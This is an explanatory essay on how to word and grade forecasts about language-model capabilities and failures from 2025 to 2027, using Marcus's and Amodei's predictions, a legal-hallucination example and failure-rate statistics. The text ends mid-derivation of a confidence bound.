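# Grading forecasts of language model failures and capabilities, 2025 to 2027

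## What a forecast of language model behaviour is and what grading it requires

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It can write an answer, a piece of software or a legal brief by repeating that prediction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Most people use a model through a chat application, and software developers use one through a programming interface. In both cases the provider adds standing instructions that the user does not see, tools such as web search, and settings such as how much computing the model may do before it answers.

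These additions can change the answer a user gets. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A user who asks Fable 5.2 a biology question may therefore get an answer from a different model.

A forecast of language model behaviour is a claim about what a model will or will not do, with a date by which people can check it and ideally a probability. Grading the forecast means deciding whether the claim came true and how much credit the forecaster deserves.

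People can disagree about how to grade a forecast years before its deadline. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations, false statements that a model produces as fluently as true ones, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts that Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic about language models, offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and then complained that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. If one person used that definition and another read the phrase in its ordinary sense, they could agree on every fact about a model in 2025 and still disagree about who had won.

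### Kinds of claim

A capability claim is a forecast of what a system will be able to do. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (Ammon News, 2026, reprinted from Engadget). By that month, OpenAI had announced that it had reached the goal (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

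A failure claim concerns a mistake that systems make. At the start of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, including that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". An incident claim concerns real-world harm or disruption in which a model plays a part. Under "low confidence", the same list includes a large-scale cyberattack in 2025 in which generative AI plays "an important causal role".

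Claims about capabilities, failures and incidents need different evidence. A convincing demonstration can settle a capability claim. A failure claim usually needs a failure rate, the share of attempts on a stated set of tasks in which the model goes wrong, because one bad answer is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Grading an incident claim depends on someone noticing the incident, tracing it to a model and making it public.

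Forecasts also differ in when they can be settled. Altman made an event claim, a forecast that something new will happen by a date. Such a claim can come true on any day before the deadline but can fail only at the deadline. Marcus's line about hallucinations is a persistence claim, a forecast that a present failure will still be there at a date. A persistence claim can fail early, but it can't be confirmed until the deadline. For example, Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people and scores them, asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dipped below 5% before then, so the answer was No.

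This biases any tally made before the forecasts' deadline. Suppose a batch of forecasts all run to the end of 2027, and someone counts only those that events have already settled by late 2026. Every event claim counted will be a success and every persistence claim a failure, regardless of the forecasters' skill. The interim score will therefore be too high for people who predict breakthroughs and too low for people who predict that problems will last. For example, Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work, would not arrive "in 2026 (or 7)". That forecast could be proved wrong at any time before the end of 2027, but it can't be proved right until then.

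Persistence claims also have an advantage, since the status quo often does last another year. Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and most of the seventeen say that something will continue or will not happen yet. A count of correct predictions doesn't measure how difficult they were to get right. Such predictions can still be useful, and some of Marcus's contradicted prominent claims, such as Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

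### The parts of a gradable forecast

A forecast that a stranger could grade has six parts: a claim, a deadline, a probability, a named system, a test or other source that supplies the deciding observation, and a judge. Few public predictions have all six. The table sets two of the forecasts above beside a question from the forecasting platform, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). (LLM stands for large language model, API for programming interface.)

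| | Fewer hallucinations | Research intern | Lasting hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI releases a product that hallucinates five times less than GPT-4 did at its release | OpenAI has an "intern-level" research assistant | Hallucinations continue to "haunt" generative AI |
| Deadline | 30 June 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2025 |
| Probability | 10%, from a crowd of 65 | "Plausible" | "High confidence" |
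| System | Any OpenAI language model product or programming interface | An OpenAI system, not named | Generative AI in general |
| Test or source | Left to the written rules under the title | None in the statement | None in the statement |
| Judge | The platform's administrators | OpenAI | The forecaster |

The platform's question resolved No, and anyone can look up the probability and the outcome to score the crowd. Altman's forecast is harder to grade, partly because "plausible" might mean 30% or 70%. In September 2026 OpenAI described its intern as a system that people direct and that handles clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced human several days. The description is fairly clear, and the company may well have built such a system. But the forecaster applied the description to its own product, and Altman's original sentence didn't specify what would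 count as missing the goal.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitively if the event happened. They credit this check to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A clairvoyant would struggle to say whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", for example. They could watch every AI system on Earth and still not know what counts as a goal, or how to tell a supplied goal from any other. The guidelines suggest replacing a broad question like this with several narrow ones that somebody can test.

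### Resolution, annulment and calibration

Resolution is the decision, after the date, on whether the forecast event happened. The judge checks a resolution source, such as a leaderboard, a test report or a court document, against the resolution criteria, which are the written rules about which observations count as yes or no. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reasonably interpret them differently, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

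When a judge cannot decide a question fairly, the question is annulled, meaning it is removed from scoring. Metaculus labels such a question "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. One annulled question asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so when the question opened, which its author hadn't known. Questions about AI are annulled too. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten was sorry that a favourite question from a 2025 forecasting contest, about an AI Starbucks order, was annulled, and blamed the difficulty of writing in all the necessary exceptions.

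Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Calibration has to be judged across many forecasts. The crowd gave the big drop in hallucinations a 10% chance, and the question resolved No, which is consistent with a true chance of 10% but also with 1% or 40%. Scoring rules, which turn a probability and an outcome into a number, can grade a single forecast, but one grade is weak evidence of skill.

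### Why 2025 to 2027 is a hard period to grade

People foresaw some of what happened in AI in 2025. The research group AI Futures Project and its partner AI Digest compared forecasts recorded in advance with what happened that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the middle forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasters answered fixed questions. Most public predictions are harder to grade because they don't, and because the things they refer to change very quickly in this period.

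A forecast about a model needs to state which version counts, because new versions may come out before the forecast is graded. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5.1 was on general sale by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Three new versions therefore came out between May, when a forecaster might have made a prediction about "Claude", and Christmas.

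Tests also age. Many that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved, and a test can no longer separate the leading models once they all score near the top. Other tests are still hard, but scores on them have risen so fast that shifting a forecast's deadline by a few weeks can reverse its grade. One example is *Remote Labor Index*, for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Nearly all were past work by paid professionals, and the median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, by the standard of what a reasonable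 client would accept.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The next best model in its comparison was Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

A forecaster in October 2025 might have predicted that some AI agent would complete at least a quarter of the index's projects by a given date. On Anthropic's figures, that forecast fails if the deadline is 31 October 2026 but comes true if it is 30 November. Nobody in 2025 had a good reason to prefer one of those dates to the other, yet the choice determines how good the forecaster looks.

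The agents' setup also changed between those scores. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. That setup presumably accounts for some of the rise from 2.5%, which matters a good deal for a forecast about one particular model but hardly at all for one about what AI agents can do. A high score also wouldn't settle every claim about jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so an agent could do very well on them without being able to take over a whole profession.

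### The court-case example

Consider an invented prediction of a familiar type:

> At the end of 2027, leading chatbots will still invent court cases in legal briefs.

The prediction sounds sensible because the problem behind it is real, and most readers would think they know what it means. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* after they cited decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026).

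Traders felt the same about a market with a similar subject, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, on the play-money site Manifold. Then they started asking what "fixed" meant, whether a language model with other software attached still counted, and "Who do we trust to say it's fixed?" The court-case example leaves at least as much open:

- Which chatbots are "leading"? Must all of them invent cases, or is one enough?
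- Does the prediction cover a chatbot that can search the web or a legal database?
- What is an invented case? UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) separates fake cases from fake quotations in real cases, and both from real cases that a brief misdescribes.
- How often does it have to happen? One fake case in a million briefs would satisfy "still" if one reads it literally.
- Suppose the chatbot invents a case but warns that it may not exist. A trader on the follow-up market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, raised the same problem about false statements that a model flags as uncertain.
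- Is it enough that a chatbot writes the brief when somebody asks for one, or must a lawyer file it in court?

The last of these decides what kind of claim the prediction is. If writing the brief is enough, it is a failure claim, and a grader could test it by asking chatbots for briefs and checking the citations. If somebody has to file the brief, it is an incident claim, and the evidence will come from court records, which have gaps. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that his list does not track every fake citation, and the UNC Law Library article points out that the public sees only the instances in which somebody got caught and a court reported it.

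Courts also take time. In a Delaware case covered by Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge fined two lawyers in 2026 over a 2025 brief. If a chatbot invents a case in December 2027, a judge might not mention it until well into 2028, so "at the end of 2027" needs explaining too. The prediction also lacks a probability, a source and someone to grade it.

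## Wording a prediction so that it can turn out false

On 10 March 2024 Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions for the end of that year. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat on one. He then asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI, and Habryka scored the list at 3.25 out of 7. A developer who posts as lhl separately graded the first four predictions. Their totals for those four were close, 2.15 from Habryka and 2 from lhl, but they agreed on the grade for only one prediction.

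| Prediction for the end of 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | lhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 1, with an asterisk | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat for anyone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 | |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 1 | 0.1 | |
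| Total | 7 | 3.25 | |

(A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.) Habryka gave three items fractional scores and marked the others true or false. He added that arguing for a total of 4 out of 7, or at a stretch 5, wouldn't be crazy.

### Habryka's inversion test

Habryka wrote an inverse for each prediction, describing what the world would look like if the prediction were wrong, and then asked which of the two fitted 2024 better. The inverse of "7–10 GPT-4 level models" is that fewer than seven or more than ten appear. The inverse of "very little moat" is that a leading AI company can make a lot of money without worrying much about competition. Writing the inverse is a good habit because a prediction can sound sensible even when it is hard to say how it could fail.

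The result depends on who writes the inverse, though. Habryka's inverse of "modest lasting corporate adoption" was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. He thought 2024 clearly belonged in the second group. But that inverse is about speed, and "modest" could equally describe the level adoption had reached by December. A technology can spread very fast from a low base and still not be widely used.

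Marcus called the critique uncharitable and said one could nitpick almost any set of predictions the same way. That is probably true of most predictions short enough to fit in a tweet.

### Which disagreements were about facts

Very few predictions were worded so that they could turn out false. Marcus's prediction about the number of GPT-4-level models, for example, left "model" undefined. Habryka used a list of models by training compute and counted more than twenty at that level, from over ten companies. lhl listed thirteen from nine companies, excluding OpenAI, and called the prediction broadly right. Marcus guessed too low if every release counts as a model, but lhl's list fits his range if each company counts once. Marcus conceded that his number was an underestimate but wanted credit for predicting many such models when few existed. One commenter pointed out that he would have been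 clearly right if he had written "7+".

The argument about a "massive advance" was the angriest. Everyone agreed that in 2024 OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5, but did release o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and announced a stronger one, o3, in December. Habryka considered reasoning models the biggest advance in years and marked the prediction false. Another commenter, who had grown more pessimistic about language models during 2024, sided with Marcus on almost every item. Marcus said that GPT-5 was his explicit yardstick, that practically everybody had expected it soon, and that he was getting no credit for saying otherwise.

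Marcus's prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" can be read two ways. He was right if the words in parentheses define a massive advance, but o1 and o3 could refute him if they only give an example. A commenter pointed out that, under the first reading, the grade might have changed if OpenAI had just named one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

The ambiguous wording hurt Marcus too. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before January 2025, so "OpenAI will not release a model called GPT-5 in 2024" would have been a bold and correct forecast. Another commenter suggested predicting instead that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale training. The commenter thought this version would also have been fairly clearly correct, but fairly uncontroversial. The two versions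 would have earned Marcus quite different amounts of credit, and his original wording doesn't show which one he meant.

Three people who looked at falling prices graded the prediction of price wars differently. Habryka saw aggressive competition and marked it true. By lhl's figures, the price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had fallen from $37.50 for the original GPT-4 to $4.40 for its successor GPT-4o. But lhl gave the prediction only half a point, because prices fell in regular steps rather than in the frenzy of a true price war, and the most advanced models cost about as much as before. A commenter leaned towards false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month.

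Nobody disputed the companies' accounts, but whether profits were "modest" depended on which companies were counted. Habryka included Nvidia, which sells the chips and was making enormous profits. Marcus meant the companies that make models, most of which were losing money, and some of Habryka's readers thought that was the obvious meaning.

Adoption is the only item that raises a substantial factual question. Marcus argued that many companies had tried AI but that a proof of concept isn't adoption. A commenter replied with surveys in which business use was growing by 38% to 78% a year. Settling the question required knowing how many trials had turned into routine use, and neither side had those figures. Even with them, nobody could have observed in December 2024 whether that year's adoption would last. The word "modest" is also ambiguous. Habryka took the phrase to mean adoption that was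 modest and would last, but it can also mean that only a modest amount would last.

All the graders who graded the hallucination item agreed on it, although "robust solution" is as vague as anything else on the list. Vague wording does little harm when the outcome is far from the boundary between true and false, but the forecaster can't know in advance whether it will be.

### "Will continue to haunt generative AI"

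Marcus's list for 2025 is longer and in places better worded. The entry on profits, for example, now excludes chip makers. But three of the "high confidence" entries say that the lack of reliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" will each "continue to haunt generative AI". What could have happened in 2025 to prove these and the list's other failure claims wrong?

- For hallucinations, the literal answer is a world in which generative AI no longer makes false statements that bother anyone. A more generous reader might accept a very low rate as a refutation, but would have to pick the rate.
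- Reliability is worse, because it depends on the use. A system that works 99 times out of 100 is fine for suggesting recipes and useless for landing aircraft. Without a named use, no measurement could refute the claim.
- A "reasoning flub" is a single mistake, and people make those too. The claim would fail only if models became better reasoners than any human, or if "haunt" means something stronger than "occur".
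- AI agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". An agent that could be trusted with ordinary office work would refute this. An agent that could be trusted only with programming might not, since a defender could call programming narrow.
- Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would "continue to have trouble with physics" (medium confidence). This comes closest to being testable. It names one product, and a grader could generate a hundred videos and count the ones in which objects vanish or pass through each other. "Trouble" still needs a number.

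Marcus has a decent reason for describing failures in general terms. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published questions that GPT-3 got wrong but later models got right. In a December 2024 reply quoted by Mind Matters, Marcus objected that improving on a specific example doesn't fix a general class of errors, especially as the published examples were presumably in the training data by then. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* gives a critic's account of the same history, in which Marcus listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve and GPT-4 could solve most of them a year later.

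A claim about particular examples is easy to refute but may not capture what the forecaster believes. If the claim is instead about a whole class of errors, the forecaster can keep defending it however many examples later models get right. One solution is to describe the class and set a pass mark in advance, and to promise a test on new examples written after the model's release.

Other entries on the list could clearly have failed. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, so one system solving five would have proved him wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that reviews old forecasts, judged the prediction correct. But Marcus also wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the big AI companies' valuations began to drop. Because of the words "could well be", that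 entry is compatible with any valuations.

Marcus counts sixteen out of seventeen predictions as correct, but he doesn't identify the miss in the paragraph where he gives that count. The total also depends on wording. In the last "high confidence" entry, he reaffirms three earlier predictions at once, and counting them separately would bring the total to nineteen.

The "haunt" claims were true on any ordinary reading. But they would have been marked true whether hallucinations became ten times rarer during 2025 or no rarer at all, and that difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a chatbot.

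### Ninety per cent of the code

Optimistic forecasts can also be worded in ways that make them hard to prove false. At a public event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about jobs. He said that "what we are finding" in programming is that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought "we'll be there in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

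Within days, Fortune (2025) had reworded the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", and its photo caption had changed "may" to "will" in the twelve-month forecast.

Amodei's sentence has a number and a deadline, so it is easier to grade than most predictions in this field. By 10 September 2025, however, its grade depended on whose code counted and how one measured it. Some readers took "What we are finding" to limit the claim to Anthropic, while others replied that "the world" meant code written everywhere.

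The Information read the prediction broadly in September 2025 and concluded that it had not come true. Its reporters asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whose answer began "Grade: F". Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that was put into use. One startup founder told the reporters that 90% might well be right for the parts of a website that users see, if code that AI had only drafted counted, but not for the systems behind them.

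In October Amodei defended the forecast to Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. He said some people thought it was wrong, but at Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

The most careful grade came that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Greenblatt drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He applied the prediction only to Anthropic's own code, which he considered the charitable reading. He counted work of a kind that human employees sometimes do, probably measured by the lines they merge into the company's shared code, and excluded code that models generate in bulk for training other models.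 He estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the code under that definition and concluded that the prediction was probably false.

Even applying the prediction to Anthropic may not be the charitable reading. A commenter on Redwood's post argued that AI probably writes a larger share of the code in simpler projects, so if the world's average were 90%, Anthropic's would be lower. But Anthropic also has easy access to its own models and strong reasons to use them.

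| Reading | Evidence from around the deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40%, in Claude's estimate for The Information | False |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50%, according to Redwood Research | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50%, according to Redwood Research | Possibly true |
| Lines merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90%, according to Redwood Research | True |

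*2025 in AI predictions* later marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. But in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Amodei said he had meant 90% of the *lines* of code. He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", and called it "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, and he set out the steps in between. AI would first write 90% of the lines and then all of them. Next it would do 90% of the whole job, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's job. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only some way beyond that.

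A model can write most of a company's code without making its staff much faster. Redwood's post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that Anthropic's staff reported that Claude was making them only 20% to 40% faster while it was probably writing most of their merged code.

By 2026 the evidence had moved much closer to Amodei's forecast. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of Anthropic's programming tool hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after Amodei made it and, despite initial scepticism, found that AI might well have written 90% of all the code produced that day. Much of that code, though, was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much code as before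 and AI writes nine times that amount, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced no human-written code.

Anthropic eventually published a figure with a definition in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that leaders' public estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is cautious, because the company can't trace all of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is generated automatically rather than written by people. Still, as most programmers would probably read it, Amodei's forecast was false at its deadline, and Anthropic's published figure was only "more than 80%" eight months later. He was right that the change would be huge and fast. A forecast of "more than half of merged code at Anthropic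 by the end of 2025" would have conveyed most of that and would very likely have come true.

### Rewriting a prediction

About twenty minutes' work before publication could have prevented most of these arguments. The court-case example, "At the end of 2027, leading chatbots will still invent court cases in legal briefs", needs the same work.

A testable prediction describes something a grader could observe, so it avoids vague verbs such as "haunt", "struggle" and "transform". It also avoids verbs that leave the probability unclear. Redwood ran into this problem when it tried to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 testable. "We expect" suggested more than 50%, while words like "could" in other statements suggested something nearer 25%, so Redwood had to guess, and settled on 50%. In the court-case example, "invent" becomes "cite a case that does not exist", and "still"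 can go because it adds nothing a grader could check.

The next step is to split bundled claims. "Modest profits, split 7–10 ways" is false if either half is false, and a reader can't tell which half the forecaster cared about. The court-case example also bundles two claims, that chatbots will write briefs containing invented cases and that lawyers will file them. The second is close to certain if a single filing is enough, because courts have already caught many such filings. The rest of the rewrite deals with the first.

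A prediction also needs thresholds, and a good place to set one is where informed people disagree. Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish interim predictions that the company expected to come true and its critics didn't. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people replaced "crash" with three revenue conditions, at least two of which had to be met: less than $1.6 billion in a year for OpenAI, less than $400 million in a year for Anthropic, and less than $8.5 billion in a quarter for Nvidia's data centre business. The comments on *Our bet* show that revenues were so far above these levels that the bettor who had doubted the crash asked for payment before the end of 2026. The conditions were clearer than the word "crash" but left out share prices, so AI companies' shares could have halved without meeting any of the three.

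A threshold can also change the claim being tested. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) publishes a grading rule for each prediction it tracks, which is good practice. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that within five years the technology would "do better than radiologists". The ledger graded this by whether demand for radiologists or their numbers fell. Neither did, so it marked him wrong, but software could outperform radiologists at reading scans without putting any of them out of work. A forecaster should check that the threshold and the original claim would fail in the same circumstances.

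For the court-case example, suppose the forecaster chooses three chatbots and a threshold of 1% of briefs (both numbers are invented):

> On 31 December 2027, at least one of three named chatbots will cite a nonexistent case in 1% or more of the legal briefs it writes on request.

One test of a prediction is whether anyone could sincerely believe its inverse. The inverse of the original wording is that no leading chatbot ever invents a case in any brief. Hardly anybody believes that, so the original was almost certain to come true. The inverse of the new version is that all three chatbots will keep the rate below 1%. An optimist could hold that view, which is a sign that the new prediction could turn out false.

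Finally, try borderline cases and see whether the wording gives the answer that the forecaster wants. This step guards against the opposite danger, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes: losing an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality in the rules. A few cases are enough to find weak spots in the example:

- One chatbot invents cases in 3% of its briefs and the other two never do (invented figures). The prediction comes true, but a forecaster who wrote "leading chatbots" probably didn't want to win because of one laggard. "At least one" should become "at least two".
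- A brief cites an invented case and adds a note telling the lawyer to check it. The wording counts this. If the forecaster thinks a warning is good enough, the prediction has to exclude it.
- A brief cites a real case but makes up a quotation from it. The case exists, so this doesn't count. A forecaster who cares about false quotations needs a second prediction.
- A chatbot refuses to write most briefs and makes no mistakes in the few it does write. Its rate is zero, and the forecaster may want to require a minimum number of completed briefs.

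Suppose the forecaster is happy to count flagged inventions and wants at least 200 briefs from each chatbot (another invented number). The prediction then reads:

> On 31 December 2027, at least two of three named chatbots will cite a nonexistent case in at least 1% of the legal briefs they write on request, whether or not they include a warning. Each chatbot's rate will be measured on at least 200 completed briefs.

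The revised prediction is less catchy than the original, and it still doesn't specify the chatbots, the set of requests, a judge or a probability. But two people who disagree about chatbots could now agree on what results would show each of them to be wrong.

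## Deciding what counts as a failure

The first version of the court-case example predicted that chatbots would "still invent" cases, and the rewritten version that they would do so in at least 1% of briefs. Those are different claims, and a sceptic could also have a third in mind. A prediction that models will still fail at something has at least three readings:

| Reading | Court-case version | What would prove it wrong |
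|---|---|---|
| At least one failure somewhere | Some chatbot invents a case in some brief | No invented case in any brief, anywhere |
| A failure rate above a threshold | A chatbot invents cases in at least 1% of its briefs | A good test in which the rate is below 1% |
| Failure despite the best available prompting and tools | A chatbot invents cases even when an expert sets it up and it can look up every citation | One setup that reliably avoids the problem |

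People often defend one reading with evidence for another. A screenshot of one absurd answer establishes the first reading but provides very little evidence about the second or third.

### At least one failure

A forecast that a widely used model will fail at least once is almost always correct. Suppose a model fails once in every 100,000 uses, and each use is independent. The chance that a million uses all go well is 0.99999 to the power of one million, or about 0.00005, so the probability of at least one failure is above 99.99%.

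Some real requests are riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each request its own "elicitation probability", the share of a model's answers to that request that show the unwanted behaviour. The probability of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of the chances that each request goes well. Much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues point out that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day.

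They also found that the risk from the worst requests grows fairly predictably with the number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A forecaster therefore shouldn't predict a year without failures just because a test of 900 requests found none.

A forecast of "at least one" failure can still be good if the failure is so extreme that it may not happen at all, but for ordinary mistakes it is almost certain to come true.

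Optimistic forecasts have a similar problem. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% probability that by the end of 2027 AI systems will "be able to write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases". This is nearly certain to come true if one such brief is enough, but nearly certain to be false if it means that no brief will ever contain an invented case. On the first interpretation, this forecast and the original court-case prediction could both come true, since a chatbot could write one brief without invented cases and still invent a case another time.

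Ren and Khoja did better with a question about whether hallucinations will be "a ~fixed problem" by the end of 2028. It resolves Yes if, for example, a leading lab shows that its latest model hallucinates roughly a hundredth as often as GPT-4. It can resolve Yes even if experts can still trick a model with specially crafted text.

### Measuring a failure rate

A failure rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. A chatbot might almost never invent cases when asked about famous constitutional questions, but often invent them when asked about obscure points of state procedure. If a forecast is about ordinary legal work, the grader should use a random sample of ordinary legal requests. Testing only the hardest requests would measure the failure rate on hard requests, which is not what the forecast predicted.

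The grader also has to decide how many attempts the model gets. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was only 17.60%. A grader deciding whether Kimi-K3 "still fails" at this kind of work would therefore get a failure rate of about 6% if one success in 20 is enough, and about 82% if every attempt has to succeed. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the average attempt but second on 20 in a row, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%.

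Programming tests show the same pattern. *SWE Atlas* (2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each task, and scores fell to between a half and a third when all three attempts had to succeed instead of at least one. It treats succeeding at least once as a measure of capability and succeeding all three times as a measure of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that an agent can vary in how it reaches a result and in the resources it uses.

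The right measure depends on whether the user can easily recognise a good answer. A programmer who can run automatic checks on five attempts and keep the one that passes should care about the best of five. A lawyer who would have to look up every citation by hand gets little from four extra briefs, so the single attempt is the natural measure for the court-case example.

Repeated attempts at one task also provide less information than attempts at different tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of its attempts on the business tasks, but over 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks, it solved 44 every time and 77 never. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 46% chance of success, it would almost never have got the same result all 20 times. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case from another test, in which 11 of 13 agents had no task in one category that they got right all three times.

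A grader who treats repeated attempts at the same task as independent will be too certain of the result. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together, and gets 43% to 49% for GPT-5.2. Treating the 10,140 attempts as independent would have given roughly 45% to 47%, which is far too narrow a range for how the model would do on new tasks.

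Even when each task appears only once, the usual textbook interval can be badly wrong for a small test because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. If a model makes no mistakes in 20 attempts, the textbook interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for yes-or-no results. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), intervals from a common resampling method contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 yes-or-no results, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 results, the figures were 91% and 95%.

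Suppose a chatbot invents a case in 4 of 200 briefs. Its measured rate is 2%, twice the 1% threshold in the court-case example. But the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the true rate could still be below the threshold.

### No failures in 300 attempts

A chatbot that writes 300 briefs without inventing a case may still have a true failure rate above zero. How high could that rate plausibly be?

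Call the true rate p and the number of independent attempts n. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

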